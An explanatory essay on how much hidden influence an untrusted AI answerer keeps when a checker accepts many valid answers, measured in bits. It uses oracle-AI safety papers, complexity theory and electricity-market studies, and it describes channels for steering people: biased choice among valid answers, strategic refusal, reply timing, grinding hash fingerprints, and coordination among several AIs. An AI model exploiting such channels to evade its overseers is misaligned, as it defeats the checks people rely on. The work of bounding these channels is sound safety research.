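# The influence an AI system keeps when it can choose among many valid answers

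## What does a checker leave undecided?

A checker is a procedure that takes a question and a proposed answer and accepts or rejects the answer. Any answer it accepts counts as valid. Many questions have more than one valid answer, so the party that supplies the answer (the answerer) also chooses which one people use. This matters for AI safety because the answerer may be an AI system that its makers do not trust. They can confirm that every answer it gives is correct without knowing why it chose that answer over others that would also have passed.

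Suppose a conference organiser has three talks, A, B and C, and four time slots, and wants a timetable in which no two talks share a slot. Each talk could go into any of the four slots, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible timetables. Of these, 24 follow the rule, because A can take any of the four slots, B any of the remaining three, and C either of the last two. The checker compares A with B, A with C, and B with C, and accepts the timetable if the slots differ each time. It accepts both "A1 B2 C3", meaning A in slot 1, B in slot 2 and C in slot 3, and "A1 B2 C4".

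Suppose that slot 4 comes at the end of the afternoon, when half the audience has gone home. C is in slot 4 in six of the 24 valid timetables, so an answerer that picked at random would put C there a quarter of the time. An answerer trying to limit C's audience could put C there every time, and the checker would accept every timetable. This freedom to choose among valid answers is the answerer's discretion, which is naturally measured in bits.

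### Oracles and checkable answers

AI safety researchers have long discussed AIs that only answer questions, which they call oracles. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes an oracle as an AI confined so that it can affect the outside world only through answers on a single output channel. Narrow oracles already exist. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, gives the calculator as an example. The safety literature is about far more capable systems, which might pursue aims of their own.

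Oracles are attractive partly because people can agree on what they want from one. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* illustrates this with groups that agree on little else, from libertarians to communists. Each would put different values into an AI that acts by itself, but all would agree that a safe oracle stays confined and answers accurately.

It is harder to establish whether a given system fits that description. The same paper observes that teaching an AI safe behaviour by reinforcement learning (training by reward) is much easier than spelling out the goal in full, but that the result is also much harder to inspect. A confined oracle can also still influence people through its answers. The paper recounts an informal experiment in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI, while others played gatekeepers who would earn ten dollars if they kept it confined.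 In three of five attempts, Yudkowsky talked the gatekeeper into opening the box. Even if the box itself is perfect, as Armstrong and O'Rourke assume from the start, the problem remains because people read the answers and act on them.

Checkable answers seem to remedy this. An organiser who accepts only three slot numbers receives no argument or offer and doesn't have to believe anything the answerer says. If two talks collide, the checker rejects the timetable. Because the check doesn't rely on the answerer's honesty, people can use the work of a system they don't trust at all. The checker also tests every answer, which is stricter than the spot checks that *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends, in which people estimate how trustworthy an oracle is by testing a random sample of its answers, drawn after it has given them.

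In both cases, the checker tests correctness. *Superintelligence 15* reproduces an old objection of Yudkowsky's that concerns what this leaves undecided. People who propose oracles tend to assume that a system that only answers questions needs no goals. Yudkowsky replies that it needs them to decide how to think, because it has to find its answers in an enormous space of possible responses. The difficulty remains even if we accept only part of his argument, because something guides the search and the checker examines only the result.

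### Search problems, NP and what nobody has proved

The timetable is an example of a search problem, which asks for an object that meets stated conditions and may have many solutions. R(x, y) means that the checker accepts y as an answer to question x. The search problem is to find, for a given x, some y for which R(x, y) holds. The related yes/no question is whether any such y exists. A valid y is a witness for the answer yes, meaning a solution or proof that can be checked quickly. Here "quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

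The class P contains the yes/no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short witness that a computer can check in polynomial time. Scheduling three talks in four slots is easy. With several hundred talks, some can run in parallel, but others share listeners and must be in different slots. Checking a proposed timetable still takes one comparison per forbidden pair, but deciding whether a valid timetable exists is as hard as any problem in NP.

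The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which every "no" has a short witness. The claim "No timetable fits these talks" is an example. A single valid timetable refutes it, but nobody knows a general way to confirm it with a short proof. Claims about all the alternative answers often take this form, such as the claim that no valid timetable comes before the proposed one in dictionary order.

The polynomial hierarchy is a series of complexity classes that starts with NP and coNP and adds further alternations of "there is" and "for every". A second-level question is whether there is a timetable that passes a quick test for every group of speakers that might fall ill. Researchers widely believe that the hierarchy never collapses to a finite level, which means that higher levels keep adding harder problems.

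None of this is proved. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) reports that, as of late November 2026, most researchers believe P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971. The nearest recent result is the proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI both released on November 23. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that concerns computing polynomials with additions and multiplications. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the field had regarded it as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

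Theorems showing that a task is hard are therefore conditional. Some assume that P ≠ NP or that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, and others rely on stronger assumptions, which can turn out to be false. One of these, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was, roughly, that solving 3SAT, a standard NP problem about satisfying logical clauses, takes time exponential in the number n of variables. Aaronson (2026) notes in *Podcast about the Topic* that an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time scales roughly like exp(n/√log n). That is still far from polynomial, so the result does not refute P ≠ NP, but any hardness result that relied on the hypothesis is no longer supported.

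The assumptions also explain why anyone would consult an untrusted answerer. If P equalled NP and the algorithm were practical, the organiser could compute a timetable without the answerer. The answerer is useful because finding a valid timetable is harder than checking one. For the same reason, the organiser cannot simply list the other valid timetables and ask why the answerer returned this one.

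### One output or many

The claim that a timetable is valid is about that timetable alone, while the claim that the answerer's aims did not affect the choice of timetable is also about what the answerer would have produced with different aims.

Computer security distinguishes properties of individual executions from properties of a whole system. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, model a system as the set of all its possible executions, which they call traces. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in that set, so one can judge each trace separately. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, and therefore a set of sets of traces, so one has to judge the system as a whole. For example, "every request gets an answer within a second" is a trace property. "The mean response time over all executions is under a second"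 is a hyperproperty, because whether one slow execution is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

Confidentiality belongs to the second group, and this caused trouble for stepwise refinement, a standard method of building software in which a programmer starts from a loose specification and narrows it until a computer can run it. Each step is correct if the new version does only what the old one permitted. Jeremy Jacob pointed out in 1989 that a correct step can destroy security, and the effect became known as the refinement paradox. *The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) gives a short example. Let v be a variable that everyone can see, h a secret of the same type, and T the set of possible values. "Set v to h" is a correct refinement of "choose v from T", but it reveals h completely, although the specification revealed nothing about it.

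With a single secret bit one can write out every case. The specification is "output 0 or 1", and four deterministic programs meet it:

| Program | Output if h = 0 | Output if h = 1 | Passes the check? | What an observer who knows the program learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | nothing |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | nothing |
| Copy h | 0 | 1 | yes | h |
| Reverse h | 1 | 0 | yes | h |

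For any single output the checker sees, two of the four programs could have produced it if h = 0, and two could have if h = 1. Each pair has one program that ignores h and one that uses it.

The same count is more lopsided for the timetable. Suppose the answerer aims either to help C's speaker or to harm them. A deterministic answerer gives one fixed timetable for each aim, and since 24 timetables pass, there are 24 × 24 = 576 ways to always give a valid answer. Only 24 of these give the same timetable under both aims. The other 552 depend on the aim, and the checker accepts every answer they produce.

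Even a cleverer checker cannot distinguish a system that encodes its aim in the timetable from one that doesn't if it still looks at one answer at a time. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) gives an argument that applies directly here. Suppose a system may output any valid timetable under any aim. Its range of possible outputs is the same for every aim, so a test for independence must pass it. If the test examines runs singly, it must therefore accept every combination of an aim and a valid timetable. Each run of a system that encodes its aim in the timetable is one of those combinations, so the test must pass that system too.

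McLean gives an example similar to the timetable, in which a system receives a set of integers and returns them in some order. Confidentiality may require that the order a low-level user sees cannot depend on high-level input. McLean adds the reverse requirement, called integrity, that low-level input cannot affect the order a high-level user sees. An answerer that steers its users is mainly an integrity problem, because the concern is more that its aims influence users than that they leak out.

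These definitions have their own weakness, because they cover what a system can do but not how often it does it. An answerer that could return any of the 24 timetables, but returned one with C in slot 4 on 99 days out of 100, would count as independent of its aims. Probabilistic definitions fix this, but McLean grants that they are considerably more complicated.

### What a second run can reveal

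Researchers in formal methods have found ways to avoid the refinement paradox. Morgan's method keeps, alongside the program's variables, the set of values that an observer would still consider possible for the secret, and forbids refinements that shrink this set. After "choose v from {0, 1}" the set is still {0, 1}, but after "set v to h" it has a single member. *How to brew-up a refinement ordering* (Morgan, 2009) develops the same idea into a general recipe. Both papers' methods require a program text that one can read and that labels the secret as a variable, but a trained neural network has no such label for its aims.

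A more modest idea is to compare runs from outside. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a property called observational determinism: if two runs look the same to an outsider at the start, they must look the same throughout. One pair of runs is enough to refute it. So the organiser can reset the answerer and ask the same question again. If a different timetable comes back, something other than the question influenced the choice, possibly just a random number. If the same timetable comes back, the organiser has learned very little, because the answerer probably had the same aims both times. The organiser would need to keep the question fixed and vary the aims, but has no way to do that.

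If a question has exactly one valid answer, only that answer can pass the check, whatever the AI wants. Checking the answer therefore also guarantees that its content doesn't depend on the AI's aims. The AI can still refuse to reply, however. Clarkson and Schneider mention a similar gap in a definition of observational determinism that allows information to leak through whether a program finishes. In 2010, Paul Christiano proposed asking an untrusted AI for the first valid answer in a fixed order, an attempt to turn ordinary search problems into questions with only one valid answer.

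### Three faults

The organiser's timetable can go wrong in three ways that are easy to confuse. The simplest is a wrong answer. If A and B are both in slot 2, the checker compares them and rejects the timetable, whether the answerer was incompetent or malicious.

The specification may also be wrong. If A's speaker arrives only at noon and nobody wrote that down, "A1 B2 C3" passes the check but is useless. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes the same problem in programming, where code does exactly what its author wrote and not what its author meant. Computer-checked mathematics has this problem too. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP came with 73,000 lines in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. As 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out, Lean cannot establish that the theorem in the file is the one people had in mind, with no premise missing and no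 definition swapped. A person has to check that by reading the statement, which takes work, but they can do it before any answer arrives and without knowing anything about the answerer.

An answerer can also choose a valid answer for a purpose of its own. The organiser may have specified the problem correctly, and the timetable may obey every rule, yet C is in slot 4 because the answerer wanted it there. Rejecting timetables that break the rules does not prevent this, and neither does proofreading the question. A hostile answerer also makes mistakes in the specification more harmful. If A's speaker cannot make slot 1 but the rules allow A there, six of the 24 valid timetables are bad. A random choice would be one of those six a quarter of the time, while an answerer looking for the mistake would choose one every time.

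More complete rules solve only part of the problem of selection. Each preference that an organiser adds to the rules, such as where C goes, leaves the answerer less freedom, and in many practical cases this will be the easiest fix. But Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that two answers that are each safe may not be safe in combination. Likewise, an organiser may be content with each of the 24 timetables and still object if, over a year of conferences, the same speaker is in slot 4 every time. No condition on a single timetable can prevent this pattern without also excluding timetables that the organiser would gladly use. For example, a rule that keeps this speaker out of slot 4 would also exclude the occasional timetable in which they speak last, which the organiser doesn't mind.

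## How much influence does a choice among valid answers carry?

An answerer's discretion on a question, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of answers the checker would accept, so each doubling of that number adds one bit. The organiser's 24 valid timetables give the answerer log2 24, or about 4.58 bits. If only one timetable passed, the answerer would have no discretion.

Logarithms make it easy to total the influence across several questions. If the organiser runs twelve such conferences a year and no timetable constrains another, the answerer chooses among 24^12 sequences, about 3.7 × 10^16, or 55 bits. The total is smaller when the questions constrain each other. Suppose the organiser repeats the conference the next day and wants every talk to move to a different slot. Whatever the first timetable was, only 11 of the 24 remain valid for the second day, so the two days together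 allow 24 × 11 = 264 possibilities. That is 8.04 bits, compared with 9.17 if the two timetables were independent.

The answerer can also return nothing. With 24 valid timetables, this 25th option raises the discretion only to 4.64 bits, but on a question with a single valid answer, the option to refuse raises the discretion from zero to one bit. Timing can add much more. If the answerer may reply in any minute of an hour, and people see when the reply comes, each timetable can arrive at 60 different times. With refusal that makes 1,441 options, or 10.5 bits, more than half of them from timing. The organiser can close this channel by releasing every reply at a fixed time and treating a late one as a refusal.

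### Leakage and optimisation power

In information theory, a noiseless channel with N distinguishable signals has a capacity of log2 N bits per use. Discretion is therefore the capacity of the channel from the answerer to whoever sees the answer.

Security researchers measure such channels by how much they help an observer guess a secret. Smith (2011) surveys a theory based on min-entropy, in which a secret's vulnerability is the chance that an adversary guesses it correctly in one try. The leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which an observation raises that chance. Suppose an answerer has one of 24 equally likely aims and gives a different timetable for each. An observer who knows the code guesses the aim with probability 1/24 before seeing the timetable and with certainty afterwards. The factor is 24, so the leakage is 4.58 bits. No code with 24 possible outputs can leak more,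 because each output adds at most the original vulnerability to the observer's chance of guessing correctly.

The older theory uses Shannon entropy, which is an average and can be high even when a secret is easy to guess. A secret that takes one particular value half the time, and otherwise any of 2^1000 equally likely values, has a Shannon entropy of 501 bits, yet an adversary can guess it half the time. Averages of discretion can mislead in the same way. An answerer with one valid answer to each of 99 questions and 2^100 valid answers to the hundredth has an average of one bit per question, but it can use all 100 bits on the hundredth question.

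*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) measures optimisation power relative to what the chooser wants. The measure is the base-2 logarithm of one over the share of possible outcomes that the chooser ranks at least as high as the one it achieved. If the answerer wants C in slot 4 and gets it, six of the 24 valid timetables are as good, so it has exerted 2 bits. If it wants exactly "A1 B2 C4" and gets it, only one in 24 is as good, so it has used all 4.58 bits of its discretion. Discretion is thus the most optimisation power the answerer could exert within the set of valid answers, whatever its aim.

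The result depends on which outcomes one counts. Among all 64 timetables, valid or not, six are valid and have C in slot 4, which gives 3.42 bits. Satisfying the organiser accounts for 1.42 of those bits, since 24 of the 64 timetables are valid, and shrinking C's audience accounts for the other 2.

Yudkowsky's measure requires knowing the chooser's preferences, which he notes is a demanding requirement. Thirty coin flips may produce a random-looking string that is exactly the one some mind wanted. People can compute discretion without knowing what the AI prefers. However, discretion is only an upper bound, and neither measure accounts for the stakes of the choice. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, which takes one bit to set.

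### From bits to harm

Estimating harm from the number of bits also requires knowing how common harmful answers are. Suppose a share p of the valid answers would bring about some event. A valid answer picked at random then brings it about with probability p, the event's base rate. An answerer free to choose any valid answer can bring it about with certainty unless p is zero.

Now suppose the answerer can choose only from k valid answers, drawn at random, independently of each other and of its aims. It can bring about the event only if at least one of the k answers would do so. The probability that none would is (1 − p)^k, so the answerer succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is at most kp, because the probability that at least one of k things happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities.

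| Base rate p | Answers on offer, k | Chance the answerer can bring about the event | Limit kp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 (1 bit) | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 2 (1 bit) | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| one in a billion | 1,024 (10 bits) | about one in a million | about one in a million |
| one in a billion | 2^30, about a billion (30 bits) | 0.66 | none (kp is above 1) |

Each bit can therefore at most double the probability of an event. If the base rate is one in a billion, ten bits hardly matter, because they can raise the probability only to about one in a million. A single bit matters a great deal when the base rate is 0.3, because it can raise the probability to 0.6.

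The bound extends to a series of n questions, even if the answerer plans ahead. Someone who picks at random among the k options each time has a 1 in k^n chance of matching all the answerer's choices. If the answerer can achieve some outcome with probability q, random picking must therefore produce it with probability at least q/k^n, so q is at most k^n times the base rate. For example, random choice puts C in slot 4 at all twelve of a year's conferences about once in 17 million years. An answerer that chooses between two random timetables each time can do this with a probability of about one in 20,000, which is about 800 times the base rate and below the limit of 4,096 (2^12) times. An answerer with a free choice among all 24 timetables can do it every year.

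### The dispute over one bit

In *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024), Simon Fischer proposes a way to get useful answers from a powerful AI that may be pursuing its own aims. Fischer suggests adding a random constraint that few valid answers meet, so that the AI has little left to choose from. The writer Gwern objected in the comments that one binary choice could still be enough.

In Gwern's example, an AI plans a search for a cancer cure and has to pick a database. MongoDB and PostgreSQL are both respectable choices, but Gwern says MongoDB shipped with default passwords. If the operators forget to change them, strangers can copy the data, including the AI. So the AI picks MongoDB every time. The reasons it gives are true, and reviewers who compare many of its plans find only that the plans agree with each other.

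Another commenter replied that the database is an important bit, whereas an AI left with two answers by the constraint can only choose between those two strings. Fischer agreed and added that measuring optimisation in bits is subtler than it first seems.

Suppose that 30% of valid plans use MongoDB with its default passwords, and that the constraint leaves the AI two random plans to choose between, which is one bit of choice. Both plans are insecure with probability 0.09, neither is with probability 0.49, and exactly one is with probability 0.42. The AI's choice matters only in the last case, and by picking the insecure plan it raises the overall chance of a leak from 0.30 to 0.51. That is a large increase for one bit, but it is well short of the near-certainty that Gwern describes, because about half the time neither plan is insecure. The other commenter thought that a free choice of database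 would correspond to far more than one bit. At this base rate that is an exaggeration, because a choice among nine random plans, or 3.2 bits, includes at least one insecure plan 96% of the time.

The remaining disagreement is about p. Fischer assumes that an answer is dangerous only if something selected it for an aim that differs from ours, and that such answers are extremely rare among the valid ones. Gwern expects insecure plans to be common, because a plan is insecure unless somebody has worked to secure it. Gwern seems right about software, but at a base rate of 30%, a plan picked at random would also leak 30% of the time. Most of the risk in the example then comes from leaving security out of the question, and the rest comes from the AI's one bit of influence.

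### Refusal as a message

A commenter named Lucius pointed out that even if only one valid answer is left, the AI can answer some questions and systematically refuse others, which gives it one bit per question. Lucius thought it might be possible to conquer the world with "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less". A kilobyte would take about 8,000 questions. Fischer agreed and thought it could be worse than a kilobyte if the AI tricked people into asking more questions, or different ones.

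The kp bound doesn't cover refusal, because a refusal isn't a random draw. If the organiser cancels the conference whenever no timetable arrives, an answerer that wants it cancelled only has to refuse once.

The organiser can narrow this channel by limiting the number of refusals. Over 1,000 questions, an answerer that can refuse without limit has 1,000 bits of influence through its refusals. If the organiser replaces it at its third refusal, there are about 167 million possible patterns of refusal, or 27 bits. But the limit must allow for honest refusals, because some sets of talks have no valid timetable. Without a short proof that none exists, the organiser often cannot tell an honest refusal from a strategic one.

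Replacing an AI also helps only if the next one doesn't continue what the last one was doing. Fischer argues that continuing it would require something like perfect coordination. The AIs would have to predict, for all kinds of questions, whether people could find the answer another way, perhaps with another AI's help, and so discover that the refusal was a deception.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

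Armstrong and O'Rourke propose limiting the number of possible messages directly. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only return an item from a list that people have vetted so that no item would lead to the AI's escape. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and allowing only shorter messages.

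The AI's reward in this design can depend on what happens after it answers, so no checker has to be able to confirm the answer immediately. For example, L might be the companies on a stock exchange, and the question might be which company's share will do best over the next week. If the company the AI names comes r-th, the AI receives a reward of (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies, so the reward is 1 for the best share and 0 for the worst.

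The scheme's safety depends on several assumptions, and the hardest to justify is the estimate of K, the length of the shortest message that would manipulate people. Nobody can measure K by trying out messages on people, and an estimate that is slightly too high removes the protection. The AI must also optimize only for the reward for its next answer, or it could spread a harmful message over several answers.

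Several AIs could also combine their choices to send a harmful message. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so specifying one takes ten bits. They might ask one AI for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can verify the first half by itself, they can reward and shut down the first AI before they start the second. But if they can verify only the whole answer, each AI can deliver half of a harmful ten-bit message.

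Some answers also become true because the AI gives them. If investors trust an oracle to predict which share will rise the most, they will buy the share it names and push up the price. If this effect were strong enough to put any of the 500 companies on an exchange first, all 500 answers would be correct once given, and the AI would have about 9 bits of discretion over which company's shares investors buy. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", where the best answer is the same whether the AI gives it or returns a blank.

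The length of a message sets only an upper limit on the system's discretion. A five-bit message has 32 possible values, so it can carry at most five bits of discretion. A much longer message can carry less. For example, a million-bit proof carries none if it is the only proof the checker would accept. Even a "yes" or "no" carries a full bit if nobody can check it. Limiting length is useful because it caps discretion even when nobody can count the valid answers.

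### How short can a proof be?

A very short answer that can also be checked would combine the two protections. Complexity theorists have studied the limits of this combination in interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover exchanges messages with a weaker, randomised checker. They call a prover that sends few bits laconic.

For some claims, a prover can convince a checker by sending a single bit per round. Suppose the claim is that two networks of points and links are not isomorphic, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, relabels its points at random, and asks the prover which one it was. If the claim is true, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If it is false, the relabelled network is equally likely to have come from either one, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. The chance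 of guessing right in all of 20 rounds is about one in a million.

In some interactive proofs, the checker knows before each reply which one it will accept, so the prover can only give that reply or fail. *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* (Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2002) notes that these proofs resemble zero-knowledge proofs, from which the checker learns only that the claim is true, because the checker could have written the accepted reply itself. The paper also proves that, within certain limits on the error, the questions with proofs in which the prover sends only one bit are exactly those with statistical zero-knowledge proofs, from which the checker learns almost nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

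Such methods probably cannot establish that a valid timetable exists for several hundred talks, because that question is as hard as any in NP. Suppose a prover could establish claims of this kind with a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, and never failed on a true one. Goldreich and colleagues show that NP would then equal coNP, so every true claim that no timetable exists would also have a short witness. If the prover could sometimes fail on true claims, but the number of messages were fixed, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Researchers expect neither outcome. The result is weaker when the prover sends more bits. With √n bits, for example, it implies only that a proof that no timetable exists could be checked in about 2^√n steps, which would be less surprising.

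Far shorter exchanges are possible if the prover's computing power is limited. Goldreich and colleagues recount that Joe Kilian showed in 1992 that, if strong collision-resistant hash functions exist, every claim in NP has an argument in which the total number of bits sent by both sides is only a fixed power of log n. A hash function turns a long file into a short fingerprint, and it is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. The prover writes its proof in a redundant form, in which any error shows up in many places, and sends the fingerprint of that proof. The checker picks a few places at random, and the prover reveals them along with evidence that they match the fingerprint.

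A prover that could find collisions could change its proof after learning where the checker would look. The guarantee therefore depends on a limit to the AI's abilities, which is a problem for a method meant to restrain an AI far more capable than its users. Armstrong and O'Rourke, by contrast, deliberately assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle.

A short argument can still leave the answerer a lot of discretion. It can convince the organiser that a valid timetable exists, but the organiser needs the timetable itself, and the answerer still chooses which one to send. The answerer can also exert influence through the fingerprint. If a claim has very many valid proofs, the answerer can try one after another until the fingerprint starts with the bits it wants. Fixing b bits takes about 2^b attempts, so an answerer that can make a trillion attempts controls about 40 bits.

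## How much freedom do ties and near-optimal solutions leave?

Optimisation problems often leave the answerer some freedom, even though they ask for the best solution. Several solutions may tie for best. The checker may also accept a solution that is close to the best, because finding the exact best one, or proving that nothing beats it, can take too long. The near-optimal set contains all the solutions within a stated tolerance of the best.

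### Choosing five talks out of ten

Suppose ten people offer talks for a conference with room for five, and the organiser wants the largest total audience. This is a simple knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable selection that fits into a limited space. Two famous speakers would each draw 120 people, four established speakers would each draw 100, and four newcomers would each draw 95. The best selections have both famous speakers and three of the established ones, for a total of 540. Any one of the four established speakers can be left out, so four selections tie.

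With a tolerance of 1%, the checker accepts any total of at least 534.6. Replacing one established speaker with a newcomer lowers the total by five listeners to 535, which still passes. We can choose the two remaining established speakers in six ways and the newcomer in four, which adds 24 selections. With a tolerance of 5%, all 56 selections that include both famous speakers pass, and so do 34 that include only one of them.

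| What the checker accepts | Smallest total audience | Number of selections | Discretion in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best | 540 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Within 1% of the best | 535 | 28 | 4.81 |
| Within 5% of the best | 515 | 90 | 6.49 |
| Any five talks | 480 | 252 | 7.98 |

The tie alone lets the answerer leave out any one of the established speakers. With a 5% tolerance, it can even drop a famous speaker, because replacing them with the fourth established speaker lowers the total by only 3.7%. The tolerance is a share of the total, and each person contributes only a small part of it, so a tolerance that looks strict to the organiser can still let the answerer take away one speaker's whole audience.

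With ten talks one can list every selection, but larger problems need a solver, a program that searches for good solutions. It keeps track of the best solution found so far and of a proven bound that no solution can beat. The difference between the two is the gap, and the solver stops when the gap falls below a tolerance set by the user. *Developing heuristic solution techniques for large-scale unit commitment models* (2025) explains that users set the tolerance above zero because closing the gap completely takes more computation. It also notes that specialists call any solution within the tolerance "optimal", so a solution reported as optimal may not be the best one. The solver usually returns just one such solution, so the user usually doesn't see the alternatives.

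### Power plants

In many electricity markets, a system operator solves a much larger problem of this kind every day, and researchers have measured how the choice among near-optimal solutions affects each party. The operator collects offers that list each power plant's costs and technical limits. It then decides which plants will run in each hour of the next day to meet demand at the lowest total cost. This problem, called unit commitment, is hard to solve because a plant is either on or off, costs money to start, and may then have to run for several hours.

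When a single utility owned all the plants, a slightly suboptimal schedule raised its costs only slightly. With many owners, it also matters which plants run. The schedule affects prices too, because each hour's price depends on which plants are on, and every plant producing in that hour receives that price.

Johnson, Oren and Svoboda raised the problem in 1997. They scheduled 17 plants over a week, using demand data from the Californian utility PG&E and a stylised set of plants. A companion paper by Oren, Svoboda and Johnson (1997), *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*, reports that schedules with almost the same total cost could give individual plants significantly different earnings. Plants whose costs often set the market price fared worst.

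Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, repeated the exercise with real offers from all 276 plants that the New England operator could schedule. They first used an older method that sets a price for electricity in each hour, lets each plant respond separately, and adjusts the prices until supply roughly meets demand. By changing only how fast the adjustments shrank, they obtained eleven schedules that cost between 0.53% and 1.82% more than the optimum of $8.07 million. A plant's surplus for the day, meaning its revenue minus the costs stated in its offer, differed from its surplus under the optimal schedule by as much as $33,641.

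The problem persisted with a more precise method. On a simplified version of the market, a modern solver passed through five schedules on its way to the optimum, all within 0.005% of it. Each of the five treated two plants with identical offers differently, although the optimal schedule treated them the same. On a fuller model, the solver passed through 38 schedules, and the differences did not shrink steadily as it approached the optimum. One schedule 0.13% from the best changed plants' surpluses by an average of 4 cents per megawatt-hour, while a later one 0.001% from the best changed them by 26 cents.

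Such differences do not necessarily cancel out over time. Sioshansi and Tignor (2012), in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?*, simulated a year of the New England market at four tolerances. One plant earned $7.3 million with a tolerance of 1%, $13.9 million with 0.01%, $9.2 million with 0.0001%, and $8.1 million when the solver found the exact optimum every day. Tightening the tolerance from 1% to 0.01% therefore moved the plant's earnings much further from what it earned under the exact optimum.

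A single hour can account for much of a year's difference. On one September day, another plant produced almost the same amount under the optimal and near-optimal schedules but earned over $234,000 less under the near-optimal one. In one hour, the price was $60 per megawatt-hour under that schedule and $502 under the optimal one, because different plants were running. Flexible plants had the most variable earnings. Some run only a few hours a year to meet peak demand, so starting a slower plant instead on one busy day can cost them much of their annual surplus.

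Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2018) report the largest sums, in *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment*. They modelled one day with 1,011 plants, using data from PJM, a large US market, and collected 100 schedules within 0.1% of the lowest cost. Two schedules tied exactly for the lowest cost, about $29.5 million, and the most expensive cost $28,324 more. Yet the amount that consumers would pay for energy varied by $7.7 million, from $48.2 million to $55.9 million.

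An answerer that can return any of these 100 schedules has 6.6 bits of discretion. But a one-bit choice between the schedules with the lowest and highest payments changes payments by the full $7.7 million. The true range may be wider, because the researchers stopped at 100 schedules and warn that these may not represent all the schedules within 0.1%. Their model also left out the limits of the transmission network, so the amounts are not estimates of what PJM's customers lost or gained.

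None of these studies found an operator choosing a schedule to favour a particular plant. The schedules differed because researchers changed a setting or let a solver continue its search. Someone who wanted to favour a plant could look for the schedule that paid it most, so the studies give some idea of how much they could favour it. The manipulation the studies discuss is by plant owners, who can misstate their costs to get a better schedule. Sioshansi and colleagues mention that critics of the original British electricity pool accused generators of this.

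### What market operators do now

Operators still accept near-optimal schedules because they have to publish results in time for the next day. MISO, which runs the market in much of the central United States, gives its solver 1,200 seconds to find the day-ahead schedule. According to *A Configuration Based Pumped Storage Hydro Model in MISO Day-Ahead Market* (2020), MISO's operating guide accepts a schedule if its gap is below 1% at the time limit. Three versions of the paper's test problem had gaps of 0.11% to 0.28% when time ran out.

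After a redesign of its real-time market, the Texas operator, ERCOT, noticed that some plants were not receiving the most profitable schedule available to them, although nothing about those plants prevented it. In *Tuning of Optimization Solver Configurations for SCED under RTC+B* (2026), ERCOT attributes this to the solver's settings and possibly to weaknesses in its algorithm. On January 8, 2026, ERCOT lowered the solver's tolerance from 0.01% to 0.00001% and switched to another algorithm. None of the problems appeared in tests of the new settings. Because ERCOT made both changes together, the tests do not show how much the tighter tolerance contributed.

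Operators also make up some of the losses through make-whole payments. If a plant follows its schedule and does not recover the costs in its offer, the operator pays it the difference. For summer 2025, Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Summer 2025* (2025) lists $9.3 million of these guarantee payments in MISO's day-ahead market and $9.6 million in its real-time market. Plants can need them even under an optimal schedule. The payments stop a plant from losing money by running, but they do not compensate a plant that was left out when it could have made a profit, or take back the extra profit of a plant that benefited.

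Sioshansi and Tignor suggest a more radical change, in which owners decide for themselves when to run their plants and then trade electricity with each other. California and Texas originally designed their markets this way, but both later moved to central scheduling.

### Equally accurate models

Machine learning raises the same problem with predictions about people. Suppose a court asks an answerer for a model that predicts who will reoffend, and accepts any model that is accurate enough on past cases. Two models that are each wrong about 10 of the same 100 people can disagree about 20 of them, if they are wrong about different people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

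*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) defines two measures of how much predictions differ among models of similar accuracy. Both compare the most accurate model with every competitor whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of it. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one competitor. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions change under any single competitor. For simple linear models on reoffending data that the news organisation ProPublica collected in Florida, the paper reports an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of about 17% at a tolerance of one percentage point.

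An answerer that wanted to change the prediction for one particular person could therefore do so for 44% of the people in the data, but it could change only about 17% of the predictions at once. The court would hardly see a difference in accuracy, because the changes largely cancel out. If nine correct predictions in every hundred become wrong and eight wrong ones become correct, 17 predictions change but accuracy falls by only one percentage point. The researchers deliberately searched for extreme models to find out how far the predictions could move. They did not report that anyone had picked a model to harm someone.

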